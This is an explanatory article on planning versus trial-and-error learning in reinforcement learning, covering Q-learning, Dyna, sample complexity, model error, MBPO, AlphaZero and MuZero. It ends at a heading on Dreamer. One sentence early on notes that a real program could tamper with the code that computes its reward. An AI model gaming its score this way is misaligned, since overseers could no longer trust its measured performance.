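# Model-based planning, trial-and-error learning and the scaling of general methods in reinforcement learning

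## What are planning, trial-and-error learning and a model?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, without being shown the right action. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers call the program the "agent" and whatever it acts on the "environment". The field grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the mathematics of optimal control. Engineers have used its methods to train programs that play board and video games, steer robots and, in the last few years, solve mathematical problems and write software.

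Trial-and-error learning and planning are two ways for an agent to find good actions. In trial-and-error learning, the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that have led to good results. In planning, it predicts where each available action would lead and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Planning therefore requires a model, which predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. For example, a commuter who takes the same road every morning because it has usually been quick is relying on trial and error. If she hears on the radio that a bridge has closed and works out a detour before leaving the house, she is planning.

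Many of the field's debates start from the distinction between planning and trial-and-error learning. People disagree about how much experience a model saves, whether the famous game-playing systems owe their strength to looking ahead or to practice, and whether a network that wasn't built to plan can end up planning. They also disagree about whether training on reward leaves an agent with lasting goals, and whether it matters how the agent chooses its actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) argue that people have exaggerated the contrast and that the similarities are more instructive. The mathematics mostly supports this view, though the two methods still behave very differently when the environment changes.

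### The decision problem

The formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each possible reward and new state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. As Sutton and Barto point out, this is a restriction on the state, not on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. One photograph of a ball in flight is not a Markov state because it leaves out the ball's speed, but two photographs taken a moment apart come much closer to being one.

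In reinforcement learning, the environment includes a robot's own motors and sensors. It also includes the computation of the robot's reward, even when the agent knows exactly how that computation works. The textbook's reason is that reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a mathematical convention and doesn't prevent a real program from tampering with the code that computes its score.

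What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourteenth step adds about 0.51 to the return.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It may be a small lookup table or a very large neural network. A value function estimates the expected return, either from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state, Q(s, a). An agent with accurate Q values for the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q value, without predicting what will happen next.

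### Learning without a model

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, fills in those numbers from experience. After each step the agent applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best action from the new state, makes a fresh estimate of what the action was worth. The bracket is the gap between that fresh estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. At α = 0.1 the old number moves a tenth of the way. Because the value of the new state comes out of the same table, news of a distant reward travels backwards one state at a time. Q-learning does converge on the best policy, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state without end and α shrinks at a suitable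 rate. Real agents approximate this by taking a random action now and then.

Policy-gradient methods need no table of action values and adjust the policy directly. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, for instance the weights of a neural network. After the agent has taken action a in state s and gone on to collect return G, the simplest version applies

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

The gradient term gives the direction to change the weights to make the action just taken more likely, and the return scales the change. For the same action, a return of 10 changes the weights ten times as much as a return of 1. The probabilities must add up to one, so on average actions with better returns become more likely and the others less likely. Most implementations subtract a baseline such as V(s) from G, so a return equal to the baseline leaves the policy unchanged. Sutton and Barto trace this family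 of methods to Ronald Williams's work in 1992.

Neither formula uses the function p. Both updates use how well an action turned out but keep no record of where it led, which is what "model-free" means. Decisions therefore take little computation, but *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a study of human and animal choice, describes model-free learning as statistically inefficient because it discards information about the specific outcomes of actions.

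### What a world model is, and how to fit one

A world model keeps that information. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state and the reward. Some models return every possible outcome with its probability, while others return a single outcome drawn at random and are often much easier to obtain. Sutton and Barto give the example of a dozen dice. It is easy to write a program that rolls them and adds them up, but harder to work out the probability of every total. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that an economist's model specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium, whereas a model in reinforcement learning is a set of transition probabilities plus a reward function, or in practice a simulator that a program can call.

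A chess program gets its model free of charge, since the rules of chess predict the result of every move. A robot in a kitchen has to fit one. The raw material is a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed. If the environment is deterministic and small, a table that stores the last outcome of each action in each state will do. If chance plays a part, the agent can count:

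p̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times the new state was s′. A robot that has pushed a door 20 times and seen it open 15 times predicts that a push will open the door with probability 0.75. The predicted reward is the average of the recorded rewards. When there are too many states to keep counts for each one, a neural network makes predictions from the state and action, and is trained to reduce the difference between its predictions and the recorded outcomes.

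All of this is ordinary supervised learning, in which every record contains both an input and the correct output. The part of the model that predicts states can be learned without any reward. Rats also seem to learn about their surroundings without reward. In an experiment that Blodgett published in 1929, rats explored a maze with no food in it and showed little sign of learning. Once food appeared in the goal box, they rapidly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start. The psychologist Edward Tolman took such results as evidence that animals form a "cognitive map".

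The transitions used to learn a model usually come from the agent's own trial and error, so an agent with a learned model is normally a trial-and-error learner as well. It can even use the same learning rule for planning and trial-and-error learning.

### Dyna

That last possibility is the idea behind Dyna, a design that Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented at the start of the 1990s. The version built on Q-learning, Dyna-Q, repeats a short loop:

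1. In the current state, choose an action, normally the one with the highest Q value and occasionally a random one.
2. Carry it out, and note the reward and the new state.
3. Apply the Q-learning update to this real transition.
4. Store the transition in the model, as the prediction for that state and action.
5. Repeat n times: pick at random a state visited earlier and an action tried there, look up the predicted reward and next state, and apply the same Q-learning update as if the step had really happened.

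The last two steps add planning to what is otherwise plain Q-learning. Planning here is just learning from simulated experience, so *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (2012) describes learning and planning as "similar in a radical sense".

Sutton and Barto ran Dyna-Q in a maze of 47 squares with a reward only at the goal. Every agent took about 1,700 steps to reach the goal on its first trip. After that, the agent with no imagined updates needed about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance. With five imagined updates per real step it needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed three. Planning helps because Q-learning passes value back from the goal slowly. Without planning, the agent learns only the final move into the goal on the first trip, the move before that on the second, and so on. With fifty imagined updates per step, the value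 of the goal spreads back through the remembered maze while the agent is still wandering near the start on its second trip.

Dyna needs more computation to do this. The fifty-rehearsal agent performs 51 updates for every step it takes. The extra computation is worthwhile when real steps are hard to obtain, for example because each one wears out a robot or keeps a patient waiting, but not when a fast simulator can supply them easily.

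An agent also can't learn from rehearsal what it has never seen. In another of Sutton's experiments, the agents learned a long route through a maze, and after 3,000 steps he opened a shortcut. Ordinary Dyna-Q kept taking the old route, since nothing in its experience contradicted its model. A variant found the shortcut by adding a bonus to the reward for any action the agent had not tried in a while. The bonus grew with the square root of the time since the action was last tried. While the maze stayed the same, the variant earned slightly less reward because it kept re-checking old actions.

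### Planning in the background and at decision time

Dyna plans in the background, using simulated experience to improve its stored values before the agent needs them. The agent can then choose an action by looking up those values. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the small amount of computation needed at decision time as one of Dyna's advantages. It also notes that Dyna typically simulates experience only from states the agent has visited, so it may help little in situations unlike those of training.

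In decision-time planning, the agent plans when it reaches a state, to choose one action there. It runs its model forward from that state, compares the predicted returns, acts, and typically discards the calculation. Chess programs work this way, as do the best-known Go programs, which use Monte Carlo tree search. Decision-time planning suits problems that allow seconds or minutes per move, but an agent that has to react at once does better with planning in the background.

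The source of a model and the use of it are separate choices, and crossing them gives a map of the field:

| Source of the model | Use in training | Use at decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Q-learning and policy gradients learn from real steps only | The agent looks up a stored value or policy |
| Given | Dynamic programming computes values from known rules | A chess program searches ahead through the rules |
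| Learned | Dyna rehearses on predicted transitions | The agent looks ahead through a model it has fitted |

Real systems often fit more than one category. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, learned its value function by trial and error over many games against itself. To choose a move, it looked a few steps ahead using the known odds of the dice. Tesauro found that searching deeper produced better moves but took longer. It is therefore often more useful to ask where a system's model came from and when the system uses it than to ask whether the system is model-based.

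### Two paths

In a simple example, an agent has walked two paths many times. The left path has always given a reward of 10 and the right path a reward of 5, so Q(left) = 10, Q(right) = 5, and the agent goes left. Then the reward on the left path drops to 2.

Each path ends the episode, so there is no next state to value, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the Q-learning update simplifies to Q ← Q + 0.1 (r − Q). The first visit that gives a reward of 2 lowers Q(left) from 10 to 9.2, the second to 8.48, and the third to 7.83. After nine visits it is 5.10, still above the right path's value of 5. The tenth lowers it to 4.79, and the agent switches to the right path. Those ten visits gave a total reward of 20, while the right path would have given 50. A planner told of the change replaces one number in its model, compares 2 with 5, and goes right the next time.

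If nobody tells the planner that the reward has changed, it has to walk left at least once to find out. If it estimates rewards by averaging its records, it may do worse than Q-learning. After a hundred visits that paid 10, the average drops below 5 only on the 167th visit that pays 2. Planning changes behaviour as soon as the model is corrected, but it doesn't speed up the correction. Dyna-Q falls in between. One visit that pays 2 puts the new reward into its table, and rehearsing that visit nine times then has the same effect as nine more walks.

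The planner's advantage grows when the change is several steps away. Sutton and Barto describe a rat in a maze with two successive turns and four goal boxes, with rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 3. The rat has learned to turn left and then right for a reward of 4. An experimenter then places it directly in that box, where the reward is now 1. A rat that plans will turn right at both junctions on its next run and collect 3, although no turn has ever led it to the new reward. A model-free rat has to run the maze again, possibly many times, before its stored values reflect the change.

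### Habits and goals in animals

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson ran almost exactly this test in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third session the injected rats had stopped eating the pellets. A day later the experimenters returned the lever but disconnected it from the dispenser, so the rats could not learn anything new about how the pellets tasted by pressing it. The injected rats pressed significantly less than the others from the start, even though the lever had been absent when they fell ill. They behaved as if they had combined the fact that the lever brings pellets with the fact that pellets are now bad.

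This procedure, called outcome devaluation, distinguishes goal-directed action from habit. In psychology, goal-directed action depends on knowing what an action leads to and on how much the animal values that outcome now. A habit, in a definition quoted in *Motivational control of habits*, is behaviour "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus", and it continues after the outcome has lost its value. Practice can turn goal-directed action into habit. When Adams repeated the experiment in 1982, devaluation sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but had little effect in rats that had made 500.

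In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that goal-directed behaviour comes from model-based learning and habits from model-free learning, and that the brain runs both at once. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* uses the labels "tree" for the system that searches through a model of the task and "cache" for the one that stores only how much reward each action tends to bring. Each system makes a prediction with some uncertainty, and the less uncertain one controls the action. Early in training that is the tree, because it chains together short-term predictions that become accurate after little experience. With long practice the cached values become reliable, while the tree still makes errors because of flaws in its model and the shortcuts that limit the computation its search needs. The cache then takes control, and behaviour stops being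 sensitive to devaluation. Like the Q-learner on the left path, the heavily trained rat has a high stored value for its action, and getting sick away from the lever does not lower it.

Sutton and Barto say the planning explanation of devaluation is widely accepted, but they note that some psychologists reject it and that other explanations are possible. Daw and colleagues put the tree system in the prefrontal cortex. Later work moved it to the dorsomedial striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, but kept the functional division between the two systems. Experiments on people give that division some support. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* reports that interfering with one frontal region shifts the balance between the systems. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, linked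 a stronger reliance on model-based learning to weaker habits. Their everyday example is learning to drive, where a beginner plans each manoeuvre and an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

In familiar surroundings, an artificial agent that plans and one that acts from habit may behave identically for years. An observer can tell them apart by their behaviour only by changing what an outcome is worth, or what an action leads to, and watching what each agent does before it has had time to relearn.

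### Language models in the same terms

Many of the agents now in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The "model" in the name is a model of text, and whether the network also contains a model of the world is a separate question. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of human-written text. This phase uses no reward, but the resulting network already has the form of a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

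The network is then trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or code with tests to pass. It writes several attempts at each problem, often with a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. The checker scores each attempt, in the simplest case with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and a policy-gradient update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) extends the usual notation of states, actions and rewards to such "verifier-based objectives". The update is model-free because it reinforces what worked without using an explicit predictor of consequences. But when the network writes out its reasoning, it uses computation on a particular problem before committing to an answer, much as a chess program does before it moves.

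## How much experience does a learned model save, and what do its errors cost?

Dyna-Q's success in Sutton and Barto's maze doesn't show how much experience a model saves in general, since a better model-free rule might have done as well. Theorists therefore study a method's sample complexity, the number of samples it needs before it is guaranteed to come within a chosen error of the best return, even in the hardest environment of a given size.

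### Counting samples

In the simplest setting, the agent can query a simulator at any state, with any action, any number of times, so exploration is not a problem. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.99 returns lie between 0 and 100. Theorists call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

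The model-based method samples every state-action pair equally often, counts where the samples led, and computes the best policy for the resulting model as if the model were the truth. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it succeeds with about

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

samples in total, leaving out constants and logarithms. No method can beat this rate in the worst case. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it comes to a million samples for each state-action pair. The number is so large because the guarantee has to cover the hardest environment.

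Plain Q-learning needs more samples. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021), Li, Cai and colleagues showed that about SA/((1−γ)⁴ ε²) are enough. They also built an environment with four states and two actions in which Q-learning can't improve on the fourth power. The gap between the two methods is a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Because the formulas omit constants, they show how the gap grows with the horizon but don't give the ratio between two particular programs.

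The extra factor comes from the "max" in the Q-learning update. Suppose two actions are both worth 50, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 45 or 55. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two estimates is 52.5 on average. Q-learning uses the larger estimate as the state's value, so noise leads it to overestimate that value, and the next update passes the error on. In the four-state example at γ = 0.99, a constant bias in each update eventually inflates the value by 75 times that bias.

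A planner also takes maxima, but over less noisy numbers. It weights all its samples of an action equally, whereas Q-learning gives older samples less weight and in effect averages over the last 1/α of them. Lowering the learning rate α would widen that window, but if α falls much below 1/((1−γ)T), where T is the number of updates, the arbitrary starting values still affect the final estimates. At γ = 0.99, the window therefore covers at most about a hundredth of the data. With only one action, there is no maximum to take and the noise cancels over time. Li and colleagues find that the sample requirement then drops back to the third power of 1/(1−γ).

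### What "model-free" rules out

Martin Wainwright showed in 2019 that a modified form of Q-learning can close the gap. His variance-reduced version divides training into epochs and starts each one by computing a reference estimate of the values from a batch of samples. Later updates combine this reference with fresh samples to reduce noise. The method reaches the optimal third power for any ε up to 1 and never builds a table of transition probabilities. In that range, plain Q-learning needs extra samples because of how it averages its data, and an agent can avoid this without a world model.

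The result doesn't cover larger errors, which matter when data is scarce and a decent policy is enough. The model-based guarantee holds over the whole range of ε, starting from about 1/(1−γ) samples per state-action pair. With fewer samples, no method can reliably beat random guessing. Chen and colleagues report that no known model-free method is optimal when ε is far above 1. They take this as a sign of an inherent weakness in model-free methods, but leave open whether one could be optimal over that whole range and still save memory.

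Chen and colleagues call an algorithm model-free if it needs far less storage than a full model of the environment, however many samples it uses. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full model has 10 million transition probabilities, while a Q table has 10,000 entries. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common definition, under which an algorithm is model-free if it doesn't explicitly estimate the transitions. The two definitions can disagree about an agent that stores every transition it experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Such an agent never explicitly estimates the transition probabilities, but its memory holds the data needed to estimate them by counting. "Model-free" describes how an algorithm is built and doesn't by itself limit what the algorithm can learn from its data.

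Other theorems show large gaps under stronger assumptions. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied environments whose state is a list of variables, each depending on only a few others. If the learner knows which variables depend on which, a model-based method needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with their length H. For some of these environments, they proved that any model-free method needs a number that grows like 2 to the power H, which is about a billion at H = 30. But they define "model-free" strictly, to mean that the algorithm sees a state only through the values that a fixed set of candidate value functions assigns to it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a Q-network that reads raw pixels.

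Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared two methods on a simple family of standard control engineering problems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. One method fits the linear model and solves for the best controller, and the other is a basic policy gradient. The policy gradient needed more samples by a factor of the number of state dimensions, so a system with 50 dimensions would take about 50 times as many. Adding the usual baselines to the policy gradient didn't remove the gap. Intuitively, each transition gives the model-based method a whole vector to fit, while the policy gradient reduces an episode to one return. But the result holds only in the limit of large samples, and the model-based method starts with the correct assumption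 that the system is linear.

Both results assume that the true environment is among the models the learner can represent. A neural network fitted to a robot or a video game may be unable to represent the true environment, so more data may never remove its errors.

### How a small error grows

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh used in their work on efficient exploration, bounds the damage from a wrong model. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states, after any state and action. If the model has the rewards right, then for every policy the predicted value V̂ and the true value V satisfy

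|V̂ − V| ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), amplifies model errors in two ways. One wrong next state can change the predicted return by as much as 1/(1−γ), and the model can repeat the mistake at every later step. A Bellman update replaces a state's value with the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Belomestny and colleagues prove that each update shrinks existing errors by a factor of γ. If every update also adds a new error e, the total therefore approaches e/(1−γ).

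Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step forever, but its model includes a 0.001 chance at each step of falling into a pit, after which it earns nothing. The table shows the effect of this error at two discount factors.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 100 |
| Value according to the model | 9.91 | 90.99 |
| Error | 0.09 | 9.01 |
| Limit given by the lemma | 0.09 | 9.90 |

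The horizon is ten times as long and the error about a hundred times as large. If the model predicted a 0.01 chance of falling, its estimate of the value at γ = 0.99 would be about 50, half the true value.

The lemma describes the worst case. The random errors in a model estimated from counts do less damage because they partly cancel. Chen and colleagues give an exact formula for the total error. At each state the agent would visit in the real environment, the local error is the average value of the next state under the model minus the true average. The error in the policy's value is the discounted sum of these local errors. A model can therefore get many probabilities wrong without doing harm, as long as the average values are right, so a planner can do well with far too little data to estimate every transition. For example, with a million states and 10,000 samples per state-action pair,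 at least 99 per cent of the estimated transition probabilities for each pair are zero.

In continuous environments, errors also build up when a model predicts many steps ahead. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an early mistake takes the model to states it may never have trained on. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds 0.01. After five steps the error is 0.07, and after twenty it is 1.87.

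### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the action with the highest predicted return, and a prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model is wrong. If 100 actions are all worth 50 and the prediction errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 5, the highest prediction will be about 62.5. The agent will still get 50, but it loses nothing by choosing that action because all the actions are equally good. In a real problem, the planner may pass over a good action for a bad one whose return the model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. Taking the maximum causes the same overestimation in Q-learning, but a planner chooses among whole sequences of actions, so it has many more errors to select from.

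This selection also complicates the proofs. The standard inequalities for sampling error assume that the policy doesn't depend on the data, but a planner uses the data to choose it. Chen and colleagues address this with a "leave-one-out" argument. For each state, they build a version of the model without that state's samples and show that its optimal values barely change. They can then treat those samples as nearly independent of the plan. In this setting, model exploitation doesn't worsen the dependence on the horizon. But the agent has sampled every action in every state equally often, so every part of the model is based on data. A robot's model usually has large regions with no data, and its predictions there may be far too optimistic.

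Such optimism does more harm when the agent can't check it. An agent that can still act in its environment can try the overrated action, observe the result and correct the model. Some exploration methods add a bonus to uncertain estimates for this reason. Undue pessimism is harder to correct, because the agent avoids the action and never gathers the evidence. Ordinary Dyna-Q missed the new shortcut in Sutton's maze for much the same reason. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records can't test its estimates by acting, so methods for that setting usually subtract a penalty where data is scarce.

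### Short rollouts

In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues limited the effect of model errors by keeping imagined sequences, or rollouts, short. Their method, MBPO, is a modern form of Dyna. It fits several neural networks to the agent's transitions, so that no single network's mistake affects every rollout. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited, which lets the agent practise for situations late in a task without using the model to predict the steps leading up to them. Rollouts often last only one step, though on some tasks they get longer during training. Soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm, then learns from the imagined transitions.

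On a simulated four-legged "ant", MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. This tenfold saving on one task was a strong result in 2019, but it depended on the simulator and on how well soft actor-critic had been tuned. Under the paper's first worst-case bound, it was best not to use the model at all. Short rollouts were better only when the calculation included how well the networks generalised in practice.

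### Predicting only what matters

Another remedy is to require the model to predict values accurately, even if it predicts the wrong states. Suppose states A, B and C have values 10, 20 and 30, and an action always leads to B. A model that predicts A half the time and C half the time never predicts the right state, but it gives the correct average value of 20, so the planner still evaluates the action correctly.

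Grimm, Barreto and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, a model is value equivalent to the environment if it produces the same Bellman update as the environment for every pairing of a policy with a value function. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true environment is left. When the sets are small, a model can ignore details that don't affect reward, such as the pattern on the wallpaper, and use all its capacity for those that do. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, applies a related idea by training its model to predict rewards, values and moves without reconstructing the board.

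The drawback appears when the task changes. If C's value falls to 0, the true average is still 20, but the model now gives 5. According to Chen and colleagues, a notable advantage of model-based methods is that a learned model can often serve new tasks without further data. A model fitted only to the old task's values may lose that advantage. To adapt at once when a reward changed, the planner in the two-path example needed a model that recorded where each path led.

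### Replay as a model

Many model-free agents keep a replay memory, a store of past transitions that they train on repeatedly. In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides pointed out that this is close to Dyna. In a deterministic environment, the table in Dyna-Q is a record of past transitions, so learning from it is replay. A neural network model can also predict the result of an action the agent never took, but unlike a replayed transition, its prediction can be wrong.

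Van Hasselt and colleagues compared two agents on 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 real actions per game. SimPLe, from Kaiser and colleagues, learned a model that predicted the screen and trained its policy inside that model. Rainbow is a model-free agent that replays stored experience, and van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted it to train more often on that experience. Rainbow did better on 17 of the 26 games. Much of SimPLe's apparent advantage in earlier comparisons had come from extra computation per real step. The result makes a well-tuned replay agent the baseline for any claim about sample efficiency. It doesn't show that learned models are useless, since SimPLe was one early design.

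The same paper suggested using an imperfect model backwards, to predict which states could have led to the current one. With a forward model, the agent may update the value of a real state using an imaginary outcome, which can corrupt that value. An error in a backward model instead leads the agent to update the value of an imaginary earlier state using the value of a real one, which may do no harm if the agent never reaches the imaginary state.

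### Keeping the predictions and dropping the planning

Learning a model may also help without any planning, because predicting the next observation gives a network something to learn from at every step, while a reward is only one number and may be rare. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called MR.Q around this possibility. It trains an encoder to turn states and actions into lists of numbers from which the reward and the encoding of the next state are easy to predict. A value function then learns from these encodings by ordinary model-free updates. MR.Q never searches ahead or trains its policy on imagined experience.

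MR.Q used one set of hyperparameters and was competitive with specialised and general-purpose agents across more than a hundred robot-control and Atari tasks. DreamerV3, a much larger agent that trains its policy inside a learned model, scored higher on Atari, but on many of the control tasks MR.Q matched or beat agents that used a learned model for planning or training. Some of the benefit that people credit to world models may therefore come from the representations a network learns while modelling its environment.

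Comparing whole agents can't show how much experience a learned model saves, because the agents also differ in network size, exploration and tuning. Rawat warns that small implementation choices can decide whether a reinforcement-learning algorithm converges at all. A cleaner test is to train the same learner with and without model-generated data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did this in *Stealing That Free Lunch* by comparing MBPO with soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm it builds on. MBPO kept its advantage on the Gym benchmark, where its designers had tested it. On most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, adding model-generated data made the agent significantly worse, even though the two benchmarks have similar robots and use the same physics engine.

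Their follow-up, *Fixing That Free Lunch* (2025), traced the failures on seven of the harder tasks to two design choices. MBPO's network predicted rewards and state changes together despite their very different scales, which made the agent's value estimates too low. The way it represented the next state also made its predictions needlessly noisy. With both problems corrected, MBPO beat soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks.

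## What have planning systems achieved, and how much of it comes from planning?

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured what MBPO gained from its model by switching the model off. The best-known planning systems are harder to test this way because they plan during training as well as during play. If researchers remove the search from a finished Go program, the network still contains what it learned from millions of earlier searches.

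### Monte Carlo tree search

For decades, chess programs relied on minimax search, which looks ahead as far as it can through every move and reply. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, instead samples lines of play and deliberately leaves many moves unexamined. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that this upset researchers brought up on minimax, yet it worked much better than minimax in Go. It still couldn't beat the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined the search with neural networks, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Experts had expected that to take at least another ten years.

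Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. Its network takes a position and outputs a "prior" probability for each move, together with a value that estimates the result of the game. To choose a move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, each with three steps:

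1. Selection: start at the current position and keep following the highest-scoring move until you reach a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Expansion: add that position to the tree and run the network on it once, to get its priors and its value.
3. Backup: go back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new value in each move's average.

The score in the selection step is

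Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, and P(s, a) is the move's prior. N(s, a) is the move's visit count, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. As a move's visits accumulate, its bonus shrinks and its average value matters more. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) set c at 1.25 plus a logarithmic term that reaches only 0.04 after 800 visits. After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

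Suppose the network gives move A a prior of 0.8 and move B a prior of 0.2, but A leads into a trap a few moves later. Simulations through A average 0.45 and those through B average 0.60, on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win). After 80 visits to A and 20 to B, A scores 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57 and B scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72, so the next simulation goes to B. If the averages stay the same, B will have about 620 of the first 800 visits and A about 180. The program then plays B, although the network gave A a prior four times as high.

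Traditional chess programs such as Stockfish use alpha-beta search, a form of minimax. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations suits a neural network better, because its errors tend to cancel, while minimax passes the largest error up to the top of the tree. The "max" in Q-learning causes the same overestimation.

### How searches train the network

AlphaZero keeps the result of each search and trains its network to reproduce it. In the example, the search gave 22 per cent of its visits to A and 78 per cent to B, and these fractions become the target for the network's priors. The target for the value is the final result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. If p(a) is the network's prior for a move, π(a) the fraction of visits and v the network's value, training reduces

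(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The next search starts from better priors and values, so it wastes fewer simulations and produces better targets in turn. A basic policy gradient scales its updates by a single return for the whole game, but here each position supplies a separate target for every move.

AlphaGo Zero was the first program to learn Go this way from scratch. It began with random play against itself, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by studying human games. According to DeepMind (2017), it beat the previously published champion-defeating version by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games.

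AlphaZero trained separately for each game. In chess it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors and running 800 simulations per move. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. Chess programmers objected to the match conditions, including Stockfish's small memory for positions it had already analysed. In a later 1,000-game match under revised conditions, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

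### MuZero learns its own model

AlphaZero's model is exact. It uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero, the program of Schrittwieser and colleagues, replaces all of this inside the search with a learned model made of three functions:

- The representation function turns the board or the recent screen images into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
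- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs priors and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero trains all three functions together. It takes a stretch of a game it has played and runs its model through the same actions for five steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted priors with the result of the search at that point, and the predicted value with the return that followed. The search can continue past the end of a game, but the environment still supplies the legal moves at the position where the agent has to act.

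In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero despite having a smaller network. On 57 Atari video games, it reached a median score of 2,041 per cent, where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester. The best earlier agent, a model-free program called R2D2, had reached 1,921 per cent with nearly twice as many frames of play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, searched old games again with its latest network to produce new training targets. With 200 million frames per game, it reached 731 per cent, compared with 431 per cent for the best model-free agent in the comparison. Later work extended MuZero to random environments, large sets of actions and learning from fixed records, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

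### Dreamer trains inside its model

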